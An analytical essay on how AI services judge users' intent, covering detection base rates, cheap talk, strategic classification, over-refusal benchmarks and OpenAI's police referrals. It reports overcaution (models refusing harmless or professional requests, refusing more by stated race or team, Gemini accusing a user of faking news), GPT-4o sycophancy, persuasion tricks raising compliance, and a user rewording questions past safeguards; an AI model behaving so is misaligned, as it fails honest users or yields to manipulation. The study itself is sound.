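Garland acknowledges that the distances for students are unknown, but large differences between groups occur. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell describes, seven detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. Current detectors may do better. Detecting scams is closer to judging intent. The scam detector in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) wrongly flagged 2.7% of ordinary conversations and 6.6% of innocent ones that resembled scams, such as a chat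 that began with a wrong number. The second figure is based on five of 76 conversations, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 14%.

### Explanations that earn better treatment

The reasons users give for a request can become weaker evidence of intent once they affect the assistant's answer. Suppose 20% of innocent people who ask how to get into an account mention a professional reason, compared with 2% of malicious people. Mentioning one then multiplies the odds of innocence by ten. But if the assistant starts giving fuller answers to people who mention a professional reason, everyone who wants a fuller answer has an incentive to mention one. Once 60% of both groups do, mentioning a reason no longer changes the odds.

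Economists use the term **cheap talk** for statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that the listener can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who has private information and a receiver whose response affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls into.

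How much the receiver can learn from the sender depends on whether they want the same thing. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state that if their interests coincide, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, and that if their interests are exactly opposed, each is always as well off as if the sender's message had carried no information.

Most people want an assistant to understand them, so what they say about their purpose helps it give a better answer. Malicious users also want to be understood, except where the truth would lead to a refusal, so they have reason to hide the intent that a company most wants to know about.

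*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range. At the other end, people can keep quiet but can't lie, because the listener can verify what they say. A stated purpose is therefore more informative when a false one is difficult to give or easy to expose. Typing a false purpose usually takes almost no effort, and an assistant that sees only the chat can seldom check it.

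Giving better answers to users who explain why they are asking can backfire. If 90% of malicious users give a reason and only 60% of innocent users do, then giving a reason is slight evidence of malice. The assistant would also be giving worse answers to the 40% of innocent users who just asked their question.

The same thing can happen with any feature that a classifier uses. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury designs a classifier to judge the Contestant by his original input, but the Contestant knows something about the classifier and can spend money or effort to change his input before he is classified. Hardt and colleagues warn that accuracy may fall sharply once people respond in this way.

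People sometimes respond to a test by acquiring the quality it measures, as when a student studies for an exam. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) distinguishes this genuine improvement from the classical case, in which the features change but the underlying fact doesn't. A thief who rewords his question fits the classical case because his intent stays the same.

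This kind of adaptation makes malicious messages more like innocent ones, which reduces the total variation distance. If the share of malicious messages distributed like innocent ones rises from 70% to 90%, the highest possible detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate falls from 31% to 11%. A detection rate the company measured before the change will then be much too high.

Making a classifier harder to game may hurt honest users. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that robustness to manipulation can burden some people more than others. For example, an assistant that required longer, more technical justifications would be hardest on honest users who write poor English.

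### What a mistake costs

A flag with a 0.09% chance of being right may still be worth acting on, depending on the harm and the response. Let *q* be the probability that a flagged user is malicious, *B* the harm that a response prevents if he is, and *C* the harm that it does if he isn't. Responding is worthwhile when *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, which means when

*q* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The table compares a severe harm with a minor one. The units are arbitrary and the numbers are invented.

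| Harm prevented (*B*) | Response, with its cost to an innocent user (*C*) | Respond if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| A killing (10,000) | A brief look by a reviewer (1) | 0.01% |
| A killing (10,000) | A ban (1,000) | 9% |
| A batch of fake restaurant reviews (10) | A brief look by a reviewer (1) | 9% |
| A batch of fake restaurant reviews (10) | A ban (1,000) | 99% |

On these numbers, a 0.09% chance that someone is planning a killing justifies a brief look but not a ban. The same chance that someone is writing fake reviews justifies neither. A company therefore needs a separate threshold for each combination of harm and response. With a single score cut-off, it would ban too many people or look at too few.

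*B* is the harm that the response prevents, which may be much less than the harm the user is planning. If a brief look would stop only one planned killing in ten, *B* falls from 10,000 to 1,000 and the threshold rises to 0.1%. The flag, at 0.09%, is then below the threshold and no longer justifies even a brief look.

Reviewing 12 million flags a week at five minutes each would also take a million hours, the work of about 25,000 full-time reviewers. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a similar dilemma in computer security, where hackers are a small share of users. Acting on every alarm is expensive, and ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. The paper analyses a compromise in which the company waits before acting on an alarm.

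### When a second review helps

Suppose a reviewer with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate checks everyone the classifier flagged in the OpenAI example. If her errors are independent of the classifier's, she confirms 9,720 of the 10,800 true flags and about 120,000 of the 12 million false ones. The share of accusations that are right rises from 0.09% to 7.5%. A second independent reviewer with the same rates would raise it to 88%.

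But if the reviewer reads the same text as the classifier, her errors probably won't be independent of its errors. The innocent people it flags are those whose messages look most alarming, so she is likely to suspect far more than 1% of them. If she agrees with half of the false flags and 95% of the true ones, only 0.17% of the flags she confirms will be correct. If she agrees with every flag, her review doesn't improve accuracy, but the company may feel surer because two judgements agree.

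A reviewer can correct the classifier if it misread the text, for example by reacting to the word "kill" in a question about a Python process. Careful reading won't help her if an innocent person happened to write what a malicious person would write. A classifier and a reviewer who both see only the text still amount to a text-only test, so the limit on *D* − *F* applies to their combined verdict too.

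New information can change that limit. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents, notes that the limit covers everything supplied to the monitor, including reference records. A reviewer who sees that the account belongs to a security firm, or who can ask the user a question and check the answer, therefore has a higher possible accuracy. A reviewer who sees only the chat and the classifier's score has no new information about the user.

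### What an imperfect flag can still do

The calculation for 1.2 billion users applies the same base rate to everyone, although some users are more likely to be dangerous than others. Suppose 1.2 million of them have written about hurting a particular person, and this group includes 6,000 of the 12,000 planners. The base rate in the group would be 0.5%, and a classifier with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would be right in 31% of its flags.

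This is a good reason to look at narrower groups, but 31% is probably too optimistic. Innocent people in this group write about violence too, so the classifier will wrongly flag more of them. If its false-alarm rate among them is 10%, only about 4% of flags will be right. The classifier may also be using the same threatening words that put people in the group, in which case the company would be counting one piece of evidence twice. Looking only at this group would also miss the other 6,000 planners, who are outside it.

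Flags can also help reviewers decide what to read first. A company that can rank 12 million conversations can read just the top 10,000. Suppose that a very strict threshold catches 30% of the planners and flags one innocent user in 200,000. Reviewers would see 3,600 planners and about 6,000 innocent people, so 37.5% of the flags would be right. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which describes a detector for malicious computer commands, similarly recommends filtering the detector's results before they reach an analyst as alerts. The detector produced far more false positives than the researchers expected.

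Ranking works only if the classifier is accurate among its highest scores, where a few strange but harmless conversations can displace the real cases. A high rank also doesn't justify punishing someone, because in the example most of the people reviewers would see are innocent, even after such a strict selection.

Finally, many offenders are careless. Some state their plans outright, and the overlap bound allows a company to catch all of them with hardly any false alarms. Finding 3,600 of 12,000 people planning violence could save many lives, even though most would go unnoticed. However, the company would learn mainly about the offenders it caught. If it used those cases to estimate its detection rate, it would conclude that nearly all offenders give themselves away.

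## When the assistant suspects the user

The classifiers and reviewers described so far judge a conversation from outside, but the assistant judges it while taking part. It has to reply within seconds, usually based only on the conversation and perhaps notes from earlier chats, and its reply acts on that judgement. The assistant doesn't have to record a reason or get a reviewer to agree. The user has nobody to appeal to, but can ask again in a new chat.

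### What an assistant can do with a suspicion

| Response | If the user is innocent | If the user means harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Goes without the answer | Goes without it too, or rewords the request |
| Give less | Gets a partial answer, perhaps without realising | Gets only the general part |
| Ask a question | Loses time and may have to reveal something private | Can make up an answer |
| Warn | Reads a caution that doesn't apply | Can ignore it |
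| Accuse | Gets an insult and no answer | Learns that the story failed |
| End the chat | Loses the conversation as well as the answer | Can start another |

Accusing a user rarely protects anyone better than refusing, because both withhold the same information. An accusation might deter an occasional user who hadn't thought the plan through, but if the assistant is wrong, it does extra harm for almost no benefit. Ending the chat makes more sense when the conversation itself is doing damage, as when someone is fixating on violence.

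An assistant that suspects a user early can also prompt behavior that seems to confirm the suspicion. Like the suspicious questioners in the experiment by Kassin and colleagues, it can make an innocent person sound defensive. After a refusal, an innocent person who needs the answer may argue, rephrase, mention her qualifications or swear, all of which a manipulative user may also do.

### What manipulation can look like

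Much ordinary behaviour can look like manipulation. A user who gives reasons for wanting an answer is trying to persuade the assistant, but this is manipulation only if the reasons are false or misleading. A novelist may ask the assistant to play a poisoner because she needs the scene, while someone else may make the same request to get the recipe for the poison. A user who says "You've misread the leaflet" may be making a fair correction or trying to talk the assistant out of a correct limit.

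Repeating a request is reasonable when the answers vary. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took prompts that six models had refused, left out the clearly harmful ones, and put each to the same model four more times in new conversations. Depending on the model, 2–15% of the prompts got both refusals and answers. A looser count raised this to 22–35%.

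A user who asks for too much and then settles for less may have reconsidered, or may be using a sales trick called the door-in-the-face technique. Jordan tested nine models with 60 pairs of requests. The large request was to rank every institution of some kind by a fault and call anyone who disagreed a fool. The small one was to name a single institution, as an opinion. Claude Opus 5 answered the small request 29% of the time when it came first and 66% of the time when it followed the large one. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the small request less often after the large one, with its rate falling from 25% to 2%.

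These models don't seem to have detected the trick. None of the 5,400 replies mentioned a persuasion tactic, and Jordan suggests that the models were staying consistent with their own previous reply. Even asking a harmless factual question first made all nine models less likely to answer the small request, by 4 to 35 percentage points. Earlier turns in a conversation can therefore affect whether a model answers, for reasons unrelated to the user's honesty.

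### A nurse who asks about dangerous doses

Suppose a user writes: "I'm a nurse on a medical ward. How much paracetamol in a day is dangerous for an adult who weighs 45 kilos?"

When a user says she is a nurse and asks about a patient, the assistant can tell that the question makes sense for a nurse, and it can notice if she later says she works in a shop. It may also notice clinical vocabulary, but a pharmacist or a patient with a long illness might use the same words, and a tired nurse might not. It can't tell whether she is a nurse, whether the patient exists, or whether she is asking about herself.

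Even proof that a user is a nurse wouldn't show what she intends. She may be suicidal or want to hurt a patient, and someone who lies about being a nurse may mean no harm.

The assistant could test her with a question about ward practice. Suppose 95% of nurses would answer it correctly, and so would 60% of the people who falsely claim to be nurses. If the chance that she is a nurse was 50% beforehand, a correct answer raises it only to 61%, while a wrong answer lowers it to 11%. But if pretenders look up the answer and 90% of them get it right, a correct answer raises the chance only to 51%, and a wrong one lowers it only to 33%.

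If a user says she is a nurse, asking "Has someone taken too much?" is probably more useful than trying to establish whether she is one, because an honest answer shows what help is needed either way. Someone planning to harm herself may still say no.

Assistants also differ in how much weight they give to a stated purpose. Jordan rewrote prompts so that the answer would benefit either other people or only the user, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the two versions about equally often (75% and 77%). By contrast, *Let Them Down Easy!* found that nine older models often answered harmless-looking questions when the stated motive was benign but refused in various ways when it was malicious. The motives in that test were much more explicit, and the malicious ones were undisguised.

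### How often assistants refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. XSTest, the first benchmark for it, dates from 2023 and has 250 safe prompts with alarming wording. Recent models answer nearly all of them, so researchers have had to write harder prompts.

Jordan tested six models on several such collections in August 2026. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused in OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject, two of the harder harmless collections, and in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The last column is the likelihood ratio for a refusal, calculated by dividing the HarmBench rate by the FalseReject rate.

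| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, written refusals only | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, with Anthropic's filter | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% | 3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% | 2.6 |
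| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% | 5.4 |

Over-refusal was still common on the hard prompts, and a refusal was only modest evidence that a prompt was harmful. The rates would be much lower in ordinary use, since these prompts were chosen to cause mistakes. The labels, like most used to train classifiers, describe content rather than intent.

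A separate filter blocked many of the prompts sent to Opus 5 before the model could finish a reply. These blocks made up about half of the refusals Jordan recorded for Opus 5, and nearly three-quarters of those on OR-Bench-Hard. Users could not have changed the filter's decision by explaining themselves in the conversation. The other models had few such blocks or none.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, 2026) propose searching for prompts that a given model refuses about half the time, because fixed collections of prompts become too easy. They try each prompt 40 times to distinguish consistent refusals from those that happen by chance.

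Professionals can face much higher refusal rates in their own field. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts in matched sets of three. Each set kept the task the same but changed the target from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous microbe, and then to one from a more tightly regulated pathogen or toxin. The models' refusal rates across all the prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, so whether a biologist got any help could depend on which assistant she chose.

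Models that refused more often weren't necessarily better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues scored each model with Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh in refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without catching more of the dual-use prompts, which suggests that it refused more harmless prompts.

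Youden's J is an imperfect guide here because it rewards refusing all the prompts about the most strictly regulated targets. One of those prompts asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, and such a protein might be the start of a treatment.

### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Some of these errors depend on the user's apparent identity. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), Li, Chen and Saphra tested ChatGPT with simulated users who introduced themselves before making a request. ChatGPT refused self-declared fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, more often than fans of any other team. It refused Chargers fans 5% more than Philadelphia Eagles fans on requests for censored information, 7% more on right-leaning political requests and 10% more on left-leaning ones. It treated Dallas Cowboys fans, who tend to be conservative, much like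 users who said they were conservatives.

Newer research finds differences by race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) identifies 706 prompts that a model completed for some stated identities but not for others. Chance could explain some of these mixed results, but it can't plausibly explain the gap in refusal rates between profiles stated to be Black and those stated to be white (*Z* = 11.32). The gap across all prompts would be smaller, because this comparison leaves out every prompt that the model treated the same way each time.

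*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) reports an even larger difference, though its test is less direct because the models played people of various backgrounds answering a survey about the stigma of abortion, rather than responding to such people. Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once for 75% of the personas whose race was "Other", compared with 8% of the white ones. No other model in the study refused for any persona.

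Even if some groups contained more malicious users than others, a user's identity would be a poor reason for an assistant to suspect them. Suppose one in 10,000 members of one group means harm and two in 10,000 of another. At least 99.98% of both groups are innocent, so if the assistant refused the second group more often, almost all the extra refusals would go to people who had done nothing wrong. A stated age is different, because a company may have good reasons to answer a child differently whatever the child intends.

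Users whom the assistant wrongly suspects more often than others have to rephrase more requests, and may give up on answers that others get immediately. They may also learn to say less about themselves, which would make the assistant less useful to them because the details they leave out help it understand unusual requests.

### How assistants refuse, and how people take it

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, studied how 16 models worded their refusals of 200 harmful prompts. The models gave a moral or legal reason, such as the harm the request could do, in 70% of refusals and cited their own rules in only 6%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologised in more than 90% of refusals in early 2024 but in at most 4% by early 2026.

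Some replies that sounded caring implied suspicion of the user. When a prompt asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and recommended a mental health professional to anyone having thoughts of harming others. That may be good advice for some people who send such a prompt, but a thriller writer could reasonably take offence. Li and colleagues used only harmful prompts and didn't ask users how they felt, so they can't say how often innocent people get such replies or how much they mind.

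*Let Them Down Easy!* does measure reactions. Its researchers recruited 480 people in the United States, each of whom tried four chatbots and put two ready-made questions to each. One question came with a benign motive and the other with a malicious one. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to turn against a group of people. The chatbot then gave one of five kinds of response:

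- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal with an offer of related help
- a partial answer, with general information but no usable details
- a full answer.

Participants rated each response on scales such as helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again. The ratings depended most on whether the response matched their expectations, and the motive on its own made almost no difference. People liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone malicious. Among the other four kinds of response, partial answers did best, lowering the positive ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did.

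The researchers conclude that developers should concentrate on writing better refusals rather than detecting intent. The study supports this well as far as users' experience is concerned. But the participants had nothing to lose if they were refused, and the researchers couldn't check that they stayed in role, so the study may understate how much a real motive matters. Motive did have some effect, since refusals annoyed participants in malicious roles more than those in benign ones. The ratings also don't measure safety, since full answers to malicious users were popular.

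The researchers defined partial answers as ones that seemed cooperative but were deliberately vague, with no statement that anything was missing. Participants may have liked them partly because they didn't notice the omissions. A nurse who mistakes a vague answer about doses for a complete one could make a dangerous decision, so an assistant that leaves something out should tell her it has. The researchers didn't test partial answers that included such a notice.

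### False accusations

Accounts of assistants accusing innocent users are mostly anecdotal. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described how Google's Gemini 3, which had no access to search at the time, denied that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles, it accused him of trying to trick it with fakes. A model's training data covers events only up to a certain date, so true reports of later events can look invented. Assistants are especially likely to wrongly suspect users who report surprising news or rare but real circumstances.

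One such story can't show how common false accusations are. Estimating that would take a large sample of conversations in which we know whether the user was honest. The over-refusal benchmarks count refusals, most of which involve no accusation. Jordan's result comes closest to a systematic check, and it points to the opposite error, since the models never remarked on a persuasion technique that the researchers were using. But it covers only one technique and one family of requests.

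### What developers tell their models

In May 2024, OpenAI published its first Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Assume best intentions from the user or developer" among the spec's default behaviours.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform that understanding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that models should use such context without overgeneralising from it, and should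 ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed.

The Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The warning is about paternalism, for example towards a user who wants to send an angry email. It applies at least as well to suspicion, because a user can't correct a model that secretly decides she is lying. But the Spec doesn't call for blanket trust, and it lists harmful instructions from users among the main sources of risk.

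Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists assuming bad intent on thin evidence among the familiar failures of an overcautious assistant. In a case much like the nurse's, it allows Claude to give more latitude to someone who asks about maximum doses and is probably a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes pose as doctors to get around its safeguards. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI relies more on rules and Anthropic more on character.

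A model may not follow its developer's published guidance. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Spec discouraged sycophancy.

Critics worry that assuming good intent by default makes a model easy to exploit, and there is good evidence for this. Jordan cites an experiment by Meincke and colleagues with 126,000 conversations, in which seven classic persuasion techniques raised compliance with objectionable requests from 35% to 51% on average. With GPT-5 mini, getting the model to agree to a smaller request first doubled the share of replies that weren't refusals, from 33% to 66%.

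However, this doesn't mean models should distrust people more. General suspicion won't help a model resist persuasion it doesn't notice, and it would hurt honest users. What the user asks for may be a better guide. Jordan took 265 requests that models had sometimes refused, all for usable material such as instructions or code, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time.

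An assistant can assume a user means well and still be strict about what information it provides. It can tell a user who says she is a nurse which doses are dangerous and when to get emergency help, without deciding whether she is one. It can also decline to explain how to hide an overdose from a doctor, even if she is a nurse.

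## What follows a flag: bans, police referrals and wrongful suspicion

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the town's secondary school, and then killed herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counts another 27 people wounded. OpenAI had flagged and banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but hadn't told the police.

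A company can close a user's account or report the user to the police, so its mistakes can do more harm than an assistant's, whether it acts against an innocent user or fails to act against a dangerous one.

### A warning that didn't reach the police

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the attack. An automated system detected the user's account in June 2025. Staff then reviewed whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her but did not tell the police, because OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. She opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed. The company found it only after her name became public.

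The classifier's flag was correct, and so was the reviewers' finding that she had broken the rules. If OpenAI made a mistake, it was in predicting what she would do next.

How OpenAI reached that decision is disputed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, about a dozen employees reviewed the account. Some saw an imminent risk and wanted to contact Canadian police, but company leaders decided the conversations didn't meet the threshold.

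In lawsuits filed in September, people who were at the school make a more serious allegation, that OpenAI's public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the safety staff. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision, and he denied that public relations had influenced it. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports both sides.

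British Columbia and the local school board sued on September 21. In its filing, the province argues, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested that claim. It depends on how the Royal Canadian Mounted Police would have responded to a report eight months before the attack, which nobody knows.

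Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that the province's first claim also depends on a legal duty no court has applied to an AI company. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A therapist has examined the patient and is trained to judge such risks. OpenAI's reviewers had never met the user, though they may have had a longer written record of her thoughts than many therapists have of their patients' thoughts.

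OpenAI wants a court in British Columbia to hear the cases. In November it also argued that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games, and asked the judge to keep the chat records sealed (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that the company has since lost that request. Outsiders need the chats to judge whether the worried reviewers or the cautious leaders read them more sensibly.

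Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for the decision of June 2025, which looks plainly wrong after the attack. Whether the threshold itself was wrong also depends on how many harmless people had written things just as alarming. If 500 accounts had contained such writing, and only hers had belonged to a future attacker, any rule that sent her account to the police would have sent the other 499 too.

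That might still be a good rule. On the invented scale from earlier, where one killing counts as 10,000, eight killings count as 80,000. If a police inquiry into an innocent person counts as 100, referring someone is worthwhile when the chance that they will attack is above 0.125%. One in 500 is 0.2%, so OpenAI should refer all 500. If the police could stop only half of such attacks, the threshold would rise to 0.25%, and OpenAI shouldn't refer them. The right policy depends on numbers that OpenAI may not have and hasn't published.

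### How OpenAI changed its criteria

In June 2025, OpenAI was looking for credible and imminent planning. O'Leary wrote in her letter that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone may be about to commit violence without discussing "the target, means, and timing" in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts had helped revise the criteria and were now helping with difficult cases. She said that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found the account today.

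O'Leary dates the work with these experts to "several months" before her letter, so it may have preceded the attack. If so, OpenAI might have caught its mistake in time by applying the new criteria to accounts it had already banned.

The change makes referrals depend more on prediction. Two reviewers can each look for a plan in the text and compare what they find. When the text gives no target or date, they have to estimate risk from cues such as tone, fixation and signs of crisis. This should let them refer some dangerous people whom the old criteria missed, but it also makes it easier to misread someone who is angry or writing fiction.

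The Next Web emphasises that all these changes were voluntary, and OpenAI could reverse them. In April, Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats. Bill C-34, introduced in June, would require crisis protocols for chatbot conversations involving self-harm, suicide or violence. In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), the founder of a Canadian AI safety group says the bill's effectiveness will depend on details still to be worked out.

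### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about 15 a week. It had 1.2 billion weekly users, so that is roughly one referral for every six million users over the quarter.

Such a small number of referrals limits how many people OpenAI can wrongly report, but also how many attackers it can catch. If one user in 100,000 were planning violence, as in the earlier example, 200 correct referrals would cover fewer than 2% of those users.

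Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the referrals were correct. Rijo notes that the company didn't reveal which countries received them, how many concerned threats to a particular person, or how many led to arrests or charges.

OpenAI says its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to news reports of two cases, one in Florida and one in Brazil. The company picked these two from more than 200, so they can't show how often it is right.

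In the best-documented case, a 25-year-old former financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and described the places she went. Police arrested him after a report from OpenAI, and a court gave him eight years of probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. Reviewers had to infer little because he had named a victim and a deadline, though the court's sentence doesn't prove that he would have killed her.

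OpenAI reports child sexual abuse at more than 300 times the pace of its police referrals for violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children between January and June 2026. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, and no comparable law sets the standard for reporting planned violence. Reviewers can also usually recognise abuse material without predicting what anyone will do, while reports of planned violence depend on a prediction.

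OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo found no commitment to include referrals by country, account bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically. The report would be more useful if OpenAI followed up a random sample of referrals and described how each one turned out, including those where the police found nothing.

Most people who are flagged will never hear from the police, but they may face other consequences. OpenAI may temporarily pause an account if ChatGPT has ended several of its chats over a fixation on violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence. The alert could be valuable if the teenager is in trouble, but a teenager who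 was writing a horror story would have to explain herself to her parents.

### The farmer in Brazil

The other case OpenAI linked to is much harder to interpret. For almost two months, a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo sent ChatGPT messages that the police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then take his own life. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The state police arrested the farmer on June 19, three days after the case reached them, because they believed he meant to kill the boy before the 20th.

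BBC News Mundo's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a hijo y fue arrestado* (2026) describes the evidence against a farmer who was arrested after telling ChatGPT that he wanted to kill his son. In one message, he claimed that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his son, and that the person had refused because the son was a child. Other messages were about provoking the police into shooting him. Investigators say that he looked up poisons and reworded his questions to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a noose at his home.

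Brenno Andrade, who heads the state's cybercrime police, said that what officers found when they arrived corroborated everything OpenAI had reported. The farmer denies he meant to hurt his son. His lawyer, Pedro Paulo Pessi, says his client was talking nonsense to a chatbot and took no steps to carry anything out. In Brazil, planning a crime is usually not enough for a conviction, because the person must have begun to carry it out.

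He spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 because of delays in the investigation. When the BBC published its story in September, prosecutors hadn't charged him. He had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son and the boy's mother, and the police were still examining his phone for any contact with a hired killer.

OpenAI also gave the police only what the farmer wrote, not ChatGPT's replies, and wouldn't tell the BBC why. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer the BBC consulted, says courts need the whole exchange. It could show whether the chatbot was reacting to the farmer or steering him, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the BBC's story.

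Her objection is strong. The meaning of "I would use poison" depends on whether a man volunteers it or the assistant has just asked how a character in his story would do it. OpenAI had the assistant's replies and withheld them, which made the evidence worse for no obvious reason.

It would be natural to count this case as either a correct referral or a false alarm, but the available facts don't support either. Much depends on what the referral was supposed to detect:

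- If it was a message that threatens a particular child, OpenAI was right, because anyone can read the words.
- If it was a sincere intention, the phone records might help. Proof that he had contacted a killer would be strong evidence against him. Finding no contact would show that he had made up one part of the story, though he could still have meant the rest.
- If it was a killing that would otherwise have happened, nobody will ever know, because the police stepped in first.

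The items the officers found don't settle the question either. The rope fits a plan for suicide, and the bottles could hold poison or something ordinarily used on a farm. If he was suicidal but would never have harmed his son, the accusation that put him in custody for 54 days was false, but the referral may still have saved his life.

OpenAI's decision to refer him was reasonable given what it knew. Fernandes herself thinks that an identifiable child could explain the decision, although she warns against investigating people merely because an AI system interpreted their words in a certain way. But grounds for sending the police to a house do not automatically justify keeping a man in custody for nearly two months. By then, the investigators could have tested the bottles and asked for the missing replies.

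### Clearer mistakes

Some cases from other kinds of monitoring are easier to judge, because somebody later established what had happened.

Many American schools use software that scans what pupils type on school accounts and devices. In 2025, Sharon Lurye of the Associated Press investigated one such product, Gaggle. In Lawrence, Kansas, it had alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues. More than 200 were false alarms set off by homework. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke about killing people while chatting with friends. Police arrested her that morning, and her mother said they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight.

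About a third of the alerts in Lawrence concerned something real, a much higher share than in the examples about rare violence. That isn't surprising, since the software also looks for signs of self-harm and bullying, which are common among teenagers. A school can also talk to the pupil, and her teachers already know her. An AI company usually has neither advantage. As the Tennessee case shows, these advantages help only if the adults use them before calling the police.

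In 2022, Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse wanted a doctor to see them. Google's software flagged the pictures as child sexual abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police obtained his searches, messages and location history, and concluded that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account, so he permanently lost his email and phone number.

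The software correctly detected a naked child in the picture, but nothing in the picture showed that it was meant for a doctor, so closer analysis wouldn't have helped. The text of a dual-use request in a chat can likewise leave out its purpose. The police reached the right conclusion because they had other evidence, the father's messages to the doctor. Most chats have no such evidence to check. A novelist who asks about poisons, for example, may have only an unfinished draft to show.

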